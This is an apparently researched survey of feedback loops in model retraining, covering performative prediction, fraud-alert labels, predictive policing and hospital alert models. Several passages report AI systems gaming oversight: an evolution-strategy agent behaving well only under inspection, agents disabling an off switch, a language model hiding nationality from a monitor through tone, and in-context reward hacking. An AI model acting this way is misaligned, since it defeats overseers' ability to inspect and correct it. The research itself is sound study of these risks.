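### Retraining that follows the world and training that steers it

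*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a mathematical theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains on the results, the new model changes the rates again, and the cycle repeats.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The theory compares two kinds of model:

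- A *stable point* has the lowest expected error on D(θ) when those data are held fixed. Retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.
- A *performative optimum* has the lowest expected error of all models when each is scored on the data that it would itself produce.

One of their examples makes the difference concrete. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts a "yes" with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the outcome. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Each retraining fits the current data exactly, which gives θ(new) = 0.2 + 0.2 × θ(old). Starting from 0, the sequence is 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, towards the stable point at μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative optimum is at μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. For cases with x = 1, the models compare as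 follows:

| Model | Predicted chance of "yes" | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one training run | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens after it is deployed. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its error is lower because the exaggeration pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Ordinary retraining fits the model to the world as it is, including the changes that earlier versions caused. Training that compares models by their results after deployment can instead reward a model for changing the outcomes it predicts.

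The prediction test by Krueger and colleagues fits the same description. Its stable point is (0, 0), but a learner scores best when its second prediction is just above 0.5. Gradient descent stays at the stable point, while population-based training moves learners away from it.

Repeated retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

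ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss is the error that training minimises, γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the parameters or data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the condition ensures that this distance keeps shrinking. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such reversals with the familiar example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest.

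Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Stable points lie near the optimum when the data change only slightly in response to the model and the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In one of its examples, retraining converges to the model with the highest error. Searching for the optimum instead is risky when the data include operators' reactions, because the lowest measured error may come from influencing the operators.

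The hurried fraud investigators are an example. Suppose that 30% of some type of payment is fraudulent and investigators review every payment of that type. They confirm fraud without checking when the model's score is above 0.9, and check properly otherwise. A model that starts with a score of 0.5 receives accurate labels, and retraining moves it to 0.3. A faulty release that starts at 0.95 receives only fraud labels, and retraining moves it to 1. Both 0.3 and 1 are stable points. Measured against the investigators' labels, the accurate model has an expected squared error of 0.21 and the faulty one has 0.

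A reward channel can therefore exist even when retraining only follows its data, as it does after the faulty release. Retraining alone would not move a model from 0.3 to 1, but an outer loop that compared live versions by their agreement with investigators would do so as soon as one candidate scored above 0.9. The convergence condition does not protect against this, because the labels change abruptly at the threshold.

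The basic theory also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it assumes the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, although they also cover extensions that drop this assumption. Investigators who have worked with a poor model for a year may distrust its replacement. The convergence proof also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks do not generally have one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the framework so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits production systems better, because people react to predictions, and two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

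### What an algorithm learns from being overruled

Operators also influence models by interrupting or overriding them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work then averages 0.5, less than sorting. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, even though the designers wanted the boxes brought in and the person intervened only to keep the robot dry.

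Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Q-learning already has this property because it updates its estimates using the best action available at the next step, even if a person forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that followed, so interruptions lower its estimate of whatever preceded them. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions). The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must not become certain too early in learning.

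Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes can also bias learning. A robot that was interrupted whenever it rained would have no data on rain if it learned only from uninterrupted trips. Similarly, a fraud team that removed every overridden case from its log would train the next model only on decisions that investigators had accepted.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this work to any situation where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. They model this as a modified-action Markov decision process, in which the supervisor's rule for changing actions is a separate component and may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its current action.

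In their main experiment, the agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task at a reward of −3. The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 of its runs, with the reward for carrying out its choice:

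| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

The supervisor kept overriding Q-learning and modified Sarsa because their learning rules ignore overrides. Ordinary Sarsa accounted for overrides at later steps and avoided the setting where they happened. The evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, found a policy that behaved well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and modified Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

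A learning rule that ignores all changes to its actions cannot distinguish a supervisor's override from damage. In another of their environments, an agent could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

Selecting whole models in production is more like the evolution strategy than Q-learning. If a company keeps whichever version performs best after human corrections, it compares total results without separating the model's actions from people's responses to them. A version can then win by making better decisions or by attracting fewer corrections. The experiments by Langlois and Everitt used tiny environments and ran for millions of steps, so they show that the difference exists, but not how quickly it would appear in a company.

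### Later tests with language models

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the Krueger experiments from 2024 to 2026. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the original researchers, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. The test evaluates learning algorithms, and a finished language model has no obvious score to pursue. A prompt can describe a score, but a model that cooperates might then only be imitating human behaviour in its training text. The author preferred to train the model briefly on the game, with no weight on future rewards.

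In the closest later experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *MONA*) trained a language model to process loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

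Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also affected how the model rewrote applications. It learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. When Farquhar and colleagues trained each step only on its own immediate reward, changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions.

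They then changed how they scored the rewriting step. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and they used the result as the score. The coded signals returned. As in the Krueger experiments, short-sighted training did not prevent such behavior once the score included the later consequences of an output.

*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* tested whether traits such as optimism grow when each generation of a language model learns from the previous generation's outputs. Training on example responses generally did not amplify the traits. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, amplified them when each generation continued from the previous one's parameters. The paper also suggests that steady user preferences for flattery could have this effect over successive updates. Some of the most amplified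 responses were so strange that a company would probably not have released the model, so a release check might catch extreme amplification but miss a gradual change.

Feedback can also change a model's behavior without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, describes an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter and retrieves its earlier posts before writing new ones. Its outputs can change in response to results in its context while its parameters stay the same, so freezing a model prevents feedback through retraining but not through context.

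### How closely company pipelines match

Company pipelines resemble these experiments in that they train models repeatedly and keep some versions over others. The resemblance is weak when the release check uses recorded data, because that data cannot react to the candidate models. Models from such a pipeline mostly track changes in the world, and they also learn any errors operators have already put into the labels.

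A live comparison can reward a model for changing its surroundings, depending on how the company divides its traffic. Suppose a canary assigns each payment at random to the old or the new fraud model, and the same investigators handle both. If the new model's explanations make investigators less careful in general, both models benefit. This resembles context swapping, because the model that caused the change gains no advantage over the other. If each model instead serves its own region with its own investigators, the new model keeps the whole benefit and may win the comparison because of it. Random assignment does not prevent this if investigators can tell the models apart and become less careful with only one of them.

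The simulations also worked at a larger scale, copying winners among as many as 1,000 learners, sometimes after every step. Most of the Google pipelines trained far fewer models, usually from scratch, so selection in them should be far weaker. But that selection can continue for years, and a model's influence on operators may last much longer than the single step it lasted in the Krueger tests.

Timing also limits the effect, because a canary can reward a model for changing people's habits only if the change happens before the canary ends. A trial of a few hours would probably miss investigators slowly becoming less careful, but a quarterly review of which version to keep could reward the model for it. The experiments don't estimate how strong this effect would be, because they used fixed formulas for users and supervisors, while real operators can notice that something is wrong.

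## Fraud alerts whose investigations become training labels

Fraud investigators have time for only a few cases, so the model usually chooses which ones they check. Each day it ranks new payments or claims by predicted risk, investigators check those at the top, and their verdicts become the earliest labels available for training the next model. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues modelled this cycle on a working system and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Checking one card can yield several labels, because investigators usually go through all of its recent payments.

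Payments that nobody investigates get their labels later, from cardholders' disputes. If no dispute arrives within a set period, such as a month, the system counts the payment as genuine.

### One classifier for verdicts and one for late labels

Investigators' verdicts are recent, but they cover only cases that the previous model considered risky. The delayed labels cover nearly everything, but they may be out of date, and very few of them are frauds (about 0.2% of payments in the data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used). In a single training set, the delayed labels swamp the verdicts. The team therefore trained a feedback classifier on the verdicts and a delayed classifier on the delayed labels, and averaged the two:

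fraud score = ½ × feedback classifier's probability + ½ × delayed classifier's probability

In tests on more than 75 million online card payments, this produced alerts with higher precision (the share that were frauds) than one classifier trained on everything. The feedback classifier alone was also more precise than that classifier, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments because it had learned from so few ordinary ones.

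The team also tried importance weighting, a standard remedy for biased samples, which gives more weight to training cases that had a low chance of selection. The weighting made the alerts less precise. The payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be frauds, so it reduced the influence of the frauds. The method worked when the researchers instead drew the sample at random from payments above €500.

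Before settling on equal weights, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving more weight each day to whichever of the two classifiers had been more precise the day before. This did no better than equal weights. In a live system, such a rule would be an outer loop that favours the classifier investigators agree with more. It could also reinforce itself, since a classifier with little weight has little effect on which cards investigators check, and so gets few chances to improve. The experiments treated every verdict as correct, so they could not distinguish agreement with investigators from accuracy.

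### How correct verdicts can leave a wrong estimate in place

Suppose an insurer receives several hundred claims each of type A and type B every day. Type A claims are fraudulent 10% of the time and type B claims 20%, but the first model estimates 5% for type B. The team can investigate 100 claims a day and chooses only type A claims, among which it finds about 10 frauds. It would find about 20 if it investigated type B claims instead. Since the team never gets a verdict on a type B claim, it never corrects the estimate. If it counts uninvestigated claims as genuine, the estimate for type B falls towards zero.

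Fraud alerts create a selective labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which cases get a label. Card companies have some protection because cardholders report many of the frauds the model missed. Insurers usually lack this protection because nobody disputes a fraudulent claim that the insurer has paid.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the insurer's problem mathematically. In their model, a claim has characteristics x, the parameter θ holds a weight for each characteristic, and

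probability of fraud = g(x · θ)

where g turns the weighted sum into a probability, for example the logistic function g(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). The insurer starts with a belief about θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each investigation. A selection strategy uses the results so far to decide how to pick the next claim:

- The *most-likely* rule always picks the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud.
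- The *randomised* rule can pick any claim, with a chance proportional to its predicted probability.

A strategy is *consistent* if the insurer's belief closes in on the true θ as investigations accumulate.

In the main simulation, claims had two characteristics between 0 and 1. Both true weights were 1, and the insurer's initial belief centred on 2 and 1. Over 50 runs of 1,000 claims each, the most-likely rule always picked claims at (1, 1), where the probability of fraud depends only on the sum of the weights. The insurer could therefore learn that the weights add up to 2, but not what each weight is. Claims at (1, 1) can't change its initial belief that the first weight is higher by 1, so its estimates end up near 1.5 and 0.5. The randomised rule picked more varied claims, and its estimates approached the true weights.

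In this simulation, the most-likely rule still selected the right claims to investigate, because claims at (1, 1) were the most likely to be fraudulent, at 88%. Its wrong weights would hurt the insurer only if the insurer ran out of such claims or the pattern of fraud changed. In the example with types A and B, the wrong estimate makes the insurer miss about 10 more frauds a day from the start.

Revelas and colleagues proved less than the simulations suggest. They proved that the insurer can update its beliefs as if it had picked claims at random, as long as selection depends only on past results. They also proved that its beliefs converge under any such strategy, and that they converge to the truth if an infinite record of investigations would determine θ. Their practical test for convergence to the truth is a conjecture. It requires the average of the matrix xxᵀ over the investigated claims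 to approach a fixed, invertible matrix. Roughly, this means the investigated claims must keep varying in every direction, which claims at (1, 1) do not. The consistency of the randomised rule is also unproved and rests on the simulations.

Revelas and colleagues also compared the randomised rule with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims and investigates the group with the highest draw. Thompson sampling learned the high fraud rates early but was poor at learning the low ones. The randomised rule had an advantage because it started with the correct formula linking claims to fraud, while Thompson sampling had to learn about 50 groups separately. An insurer that mainly wants to catch fraud may also accept imprecise estimates for low-risk claims. They ran no test on real claims, which would require a set that an insurer had investigated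 at random.

Randomising reduces the number of frauds found even after the true rates are known. With equal numbers of type A and type B claims, the randomised rule would at first send two-thirds of investigations to type A and find about 13 frauds a day, already more than 10. Once the estimated rates matched the true ones, it would send two-thirds to type B and find about 17. A team that knew the rates and never randomised would find 20.

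### Patrols that follow their own discoveries

Police departments had the same problem with software that decides where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models it as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area of a city. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. In this model, all patrols eventually go to one area even when the incident rates are nearly identical, at 10% and 11%.

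If p is the share of balls for the 11% area, the expected number of new balls per day is 0.11 × p for that area and 0.10 × (1 − p) for the other. An area therefore gains balls partly because police already patrol it often. Every recorded incident is real, but the count isn't adjusted for how often police patrol each area.

The correction is to drop some discovered incidents, and a larger share of them in areas that police patrol more. If an incident adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, the expected numbers of balls added become 0.11 × p(1 − p) and 0.10 × p(1 − p). Their ratio no longer depends on p, and patrols settle at about 52% and 48%. Incidents reported by residents reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it, so cardholders' disputes may not fully protect a card company from the same effect.

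The correction works because each area still has some chance of being patrolled. Under the most-likely rule, type B claims are never investigated, so reweighting cannot recover the missing information about them.

### Blocked applications that count as frauds

Some companies fill in the missing labels with the model's own decisions. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) says it is common to label blocked cases as fraud when training later models, although nobody can confirm that they were fraudulent.

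Pombal and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, simulated the practice on more than 500,000 real applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained and tested models four times, moving forward a month each time. After the first round, they labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had blocked, in both the training and the validation data. They set each model's threshold to block 5% of the genuine applications in the validation data, a common limit for banks.

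Even with a 5% limit, most fraud labels could be false because genuine applicants vastly outnumber fraudsters. Of 10,000 applications, 100 would be fraudulent and 9,900 genuine. Blocking 5% of the genuine ones would add 495 false labels, so the next model would learn from 595 applications labeled as fraud, 83% of them genuine.

The share of genuine applicants that the models blocked rose well above 5%, and for the older of two age groups it went from 8% to 30% between the first and last rounds. The team in the simulation would not have noticed, because its validation data counted earlier mistakes as correct. Setting a separate threshold for each age group, meant to equalise the error rates, did not stop the real rates from diverging. Dropping the oldest training data seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and real error rates, but it widened the gap between the age groups.

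This loop is not a hidden reward channel because the block is automatic, not an operator's reaction. It would become one if investigators did the blocking and tended to follow the score.

### When the score affects the verdict

In the insurer's example, every verdict is correct, but the claims that get one are a biased sample. This sampling bias does not meet the third condition for a reward channel. A channel also needs verdicts that depend, as the hurried investigators' did, on the score or on something the score affects, such as workload.

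Suppose investigators receive 100 alerts a day but have time to call only 60 cardholders. They start with the highest scores and mark the last 40 payments as genuine without calling. If half the payments in each group are fraudulent, the next model trains on 30 frauds labeled correctly and 20 labeled as genuine. It gives lower scores to payments like those 40, which may then stop triggering alerts. Payments like those at the top keep their high scores partly because earlier high scores got them investigated. Later disputes can correct this only if the pipeline lets a dispute replace an investigator's verdict.

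Investigators' mistakes do less damage when they are unrelated to the score. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024) trained an algorithm on simulated labels, 30% of them wrong at random, and it became more accurate than the labels. Random errors partly cancel out over many cases, but errors that follow the score all push in the same direction. The study also simulated this feedback loop, though in particle physics rather than fraud detection, using simulated staff whose labels depended on the algorithm's earlier outputs.

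No published study appears to have measured the whole channel in fraud work, from the score investigators see, through their verdicts, to the next model's scores. Two experiments bear on the first step, the score's effect on verdicts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), people judging possible frauds were faster when they saw the model's score along with the data, but significantly less accurate than when they saw the data alone. The score therefore seems to have changed some verdicts for the worse. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested three fraud analysts, who caught a similar share of frauds with and without the score. Neither result shows how strong the effect would be in a busy department. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe shows investigators the scores, so the conditions for a channel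 exist in practice.

A team is unlikely to notice a channel by testing its model against old verdicts. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that analyse company data, the agent must find delivery couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained a model on earlier couriers, labelling them as thieves if the company's risk engine had deactivated them or its staff had confirmed a theft. The prompt had recommended these labels, and the agent noted that they were only proxies. The model scored 0.932 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score measured agreement with the company's past decisions, while the evidence that distinguished thieves from unlucky couriers was elsewhere in the company's data.

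### What random investigations cost and teach

In the insurer's example, random checks risk missing a few frauds but can help the team find many more. Suppose the team moves five of its 100 daily investigations to type B. If the model's 5% estimate were right, the team would find five fewer frauds over 20 days. Because the true rate is 20%, it instead finds about 20 frauds in 100 type B claims, far more than the five expected at a 5% rate. The team can then switch to type B and find 10 more frauds every day.

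Card payments are much less suited to random checks. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day would find one fraud every 100 days. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested this on 60 days of real payments, about 12 million, with 100 checks a day. Using five of the checks on random payments did significantly worse than always checking the riskiest. They got the best results by checking only the riskiest payments and adding 1,000 random unchecked ones to the training data, labelled as genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. This is fairly safe for card payments because only about two of the 1,000 labels are likely to be wrong, but with type B claims 200 would be.

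Too few random checks can also create work. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a company that may approve payments automatically only while random audits show that the fraud rate among them is acceptably low. On a public set of online payments, with labels arriving after three days, the total share of payments needing human review depended on the audit rate as follows:

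| Payments audited at random | Total human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the company had too little evidence to automate much, so more payments went to investigators. Above 10%, the audits took up the time that automation saved. The best rate depended on the data set and the delay in labels. Deng also proved that no audit of past payments can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes.

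Even the lowest of these workloads is far more than a team like the one Carcillo and colleagues studied could handle, since that team checks 100 cards a day while about 200,000 payments arrive. Random investigations are therefore most useful where fraud is fairly common and victims do not report it, as in insurance. Where the model blocks payments automatically, Tax and colleagues suggest a control group of payments that the company always approves. This gives unbiased labels, but the company has to let some fraud through.

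Investigators may also resist. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected them to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. The score can still influence the verdict on randomly chosen cases, since an investigator who sees 0.02 may close the case without calling anyone. A team that wants independent labels would have to hide the score on these cases and accept that each one may take longer.

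## Hospital models that learn from treatment and from ignored alerts

Treating a patient can change whether they deteriorate, whereas investigating a payment does not change whether it was fraudulent. When a model correctly warns that a patient is at risk and clinicians prevent the harm, the record shows a warning followed by a good outcome, just as it would after a false alarm. If a pipeline retrains the model whenever its accuracy appears to fall, successful warnings can therefore trigger retraining. At least one hospital system has built a more direct feedback loop by training a model on the alerts that clinicians ignored and using it to decide which alerts to hide.

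### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a ward patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians who see a high risk may give fluids and hydrocortisone straight away. If the patient's blood pressure then stays up, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

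Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The ward treats all 100, which reduces that number to 20. Comparing predictions with outcomes will then show half as many events as the model predicted, even though it correctly estimated the patients' risk without extra treatment.

An accuracy trigger may now go off. The example model card in *SMART*, a format for documenting clinical AI, calls for a new validation if the model's AUROC falls below 0.72 or if prevalence shifts by more than 10%. AUROC is the chance that the model scored a random patient who had the event higher than a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Successful treatment can set off both triggers, because it lowers the apparent AUROC and makes the event rarer. A validation gives people a chance to find the cause,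 but if the model were retrained automatically, where medical device rules allow it, it would learn from the new records that such patients have a 20% risk.

If the ward's alert threshold is 30%, the new model raises no alert for these patients. Clinicians who relied on the alerts may stop giving the extra treatment, and the share who deteriorate will return to 40 in 100. A model trained only on that latest period will again predict 40%, so the ward would alternate between giving these patients the extra treatment and not giving it.

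This loop meets the first two conditions for a reward channel but not the third. A warning prompts treatment, and the treatment changes the training data, but successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. If clinicians ignore a correct warning, the patient deteriorates and the warning is still labeled correct. The label records what happened to the patient, not what the clinician thought of the warning, so the same reaction would have confirmed the prediction if the treatment had failed.

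The opposite happens when a prediction leads clinicians to treat less. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon and surgeons decide against an operation that would have helped, the patient's death confirms the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still harm patients. An outer loop that keeps whichever model is most accurate in use could favour such a model.

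### Retraining on 130,000 simulated cases

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. When a model correctly predicted a death or a kidney injury, the simulation could change the record to show that clinicians had prevented it. The share of correct predictions changed in this way ranged from 0 to 75%.

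They tested three scenarios. The final article appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. The table takes its ranges from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* and includes one example of each from the preprint. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Effective accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct and that no other change in care had made out of date.

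| Scenario | Relative loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model after clinicians have used it | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Train a new mortality model after clinicians have used a kidney-injury model | 8–15% of specificity | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Use the kidney-injury and mortality models together | 1–28% of effective accuracy | 0.49 to 0.35 |

The 39% loss is large in practice. The team reset the threshold after each retraining so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. At that threshold, the retrained model flagged 73 of every 100 patients who survived, compared with 56 without the feedback. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the sepsis ward example suggests. Performance fell mostly in the first two or three retrainings, then roughly stabilised.

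This loss occurred at the lowest setting above zero, where 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell by 20% at that setting and by 31% when half of the correct warnings prevented a death. The loss less than doubled when prevention rose tenfold, which suggests that something else contributed to it.

Neglect is one possible explanation. In the main runs, the researchers also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk came to harm because staff gave them less attention. If a tenth of patients would otherwise die, the lowest setting removes about 4.5 deaths per 1,000 patients from the records and neglect adds about 4. The added deaths are among patients who looked safe, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also impaired models when they assumed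 little or no neglect, so neglect can only be part of the explanation.

In the second scenario, a kidney model already in use can distort the training data for a new mortality model that nobody has used yet. Of the 1,074 deaths in that data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The team building the mortality model might not know that the kidney model had influenced care. The new model tended to overestimate risk in this scenario, so altered labels do not always make patients look safer.

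The third scenario has no retraining, so it has no feedback loop. The researchers assumed that acting on one model's prediction changes the patient enough to invalidate the other model's prediction. Their result shows how often two models would conflict under that assumption, not how often real predictions become wrong.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies in the first two scenarios. One added a feature to the training data showing whether clinicians had acted on a prediction for that patient, but models relied on it too heavily. The other excluded patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on, which removes many of the patients whose data matter most for training. Neither fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on, which the researchers urged hospitals to start keeping.

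Never retraining a model is also unsafe. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because its patients had changed. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that predictive models need regular maintenance, but he rejected the conclusion that they are unreliable.

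### Telling success from decay

A good model can appear to perform badly when its alerts lead to treatment that prevents the outcomes it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect by taking a published model of patient deterioration and changing only the outcomes. If the model flagged a patient who had received no treatment in the original records, the simulation added treatment with some probability, and the treatment prevented the bad outcome with some probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The team first presented this result in a 2025 article.

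An AUROC of 0.24 is far worse than guessing, but effective treatment can explain it here. If treatment saves nearly everyone the model flags, most of the remaining bad outcomes are among patients with low scores. The patients who deteriorate then have lower scores than those who do not, so the model appears to rank patients in reverse order of risk. A hospital that judged the model by this figure alone might abandon it, even though treating the flagged patients was preventing almost all the harm the model predicted.

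The 2026 paper proposes a correction. In words, its formula for the share of alerts that were right is:

true precision = observed precision + (bad outcomes prevented because of the model ÷ number of alerts)

On the sepsis ward, 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the observed precision is 20%. The alerts led to 100 extra treatments, each of which lowered the patient's risk by 20 percentage points, so the treatments prevented 20 deteriorations. Counting those as well gives a true precision of (20 + 20)/100 = 40%, which is what the model predicted.

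The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed the treatment lowered risk by only 10 points, it would calculate 30% and conclude that the model had got worse. Estimating the effect from hospital records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and nobody can test that assumption with the same records. Ansari and colleagues tested the correction only on simulated patients, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

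If the model influences care only through its alerts, the share of patients without an alert who stay well is one measure that needs no correction. The model did not affect these patients' treatment, so their outcomes still show whether it is missing people.

The simpler remedies also have problems. A hospital could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, which gives clean data but may put those patients at risk once clinicians depend on the alerts. It could track whether patients do better overall, but a lack of improvement might only mean that clinicians distrust the model or have no effective treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that checking the model only on untreated patients can raise too many false alarms about the model, because clinicians' responses to it change over time.

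There is little evidence from real deployments, and no published deployment appears to show the whole sequence from successful treatment to a retrained model that misses patients. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery was modestly but significantly lower in live use than in development. Clinicians intervened in response to some of its outputs, but the live patients also differed from those in the original data, so the study cannot separate the two possible causes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* examined models from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, and found lower accuracy than the company had reported. For Epic's end-of-life index, the pooled AUROC was 0.76, compared with the company's figure of 0.89. Treatment probably explains little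 of that gap, since such an index mainly prompts conversations about a patient's wishes.

### Hiding the alerts that clinicians ignore

Hospital software also uses fixed rules to raise alerts, for instance when two drugs may interact or a vaccination is due. Clinicians receive so many that they start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. At New York University's hospital system, the number of different alerts that could interrupt a clinician rose from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018.

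In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe a model they built to reduce the number of alerts reminding clinicians that a patient was eligible for the shingles vaccine. They trained it on 695,311 alerts shown to 780 clinicians since January 2017. The training label was whether the clinician interacted with the alert or ordered the vaccine during the visit. Postponing the vaccine or recording a refusal counted as interacting, but ignoring or closing the alert did not.

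The model used facts about the patient and the clinician, but its most influential input was the clinician's own history of responding to alerts. Clinicians had interacted with anywhere from 0% to 92% of their alerts. For two equally eligible patients, one doctor could therefore see a reminder while the other did not, only because the second had ignored more reminders in the past.

The system retrained every night on the previous day's data and set a threshold meant to hide the lowest-scoring half of the alerts. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 alerts that the model would have hidden. Chen and colleagues then ran a six-week pilot, switching the system on and off in alternate weeks, and exempted patients' first primary care visits:

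| Weekly average | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Alerts with an interaction | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

The system suppressed 43.7% of potential alerts, and neither interactions nor orders fell significantly. This is good for clinicians' time, but three weeks in each condition was too short to rule out even a 10% fall in orders. The pilot also did not measure how many patients eventually got the vaccine or developed shingles.

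Chen and colleagues also reported that the ratio of orders to ignored alerts rose by 78%, from 5.7% to 10.1%. That ratio is a poor guide to whether the system hid the right alerts, because it rises whenever the system hides alerts that doctors would have ignored, including ones they should have acted on but were too busy to.

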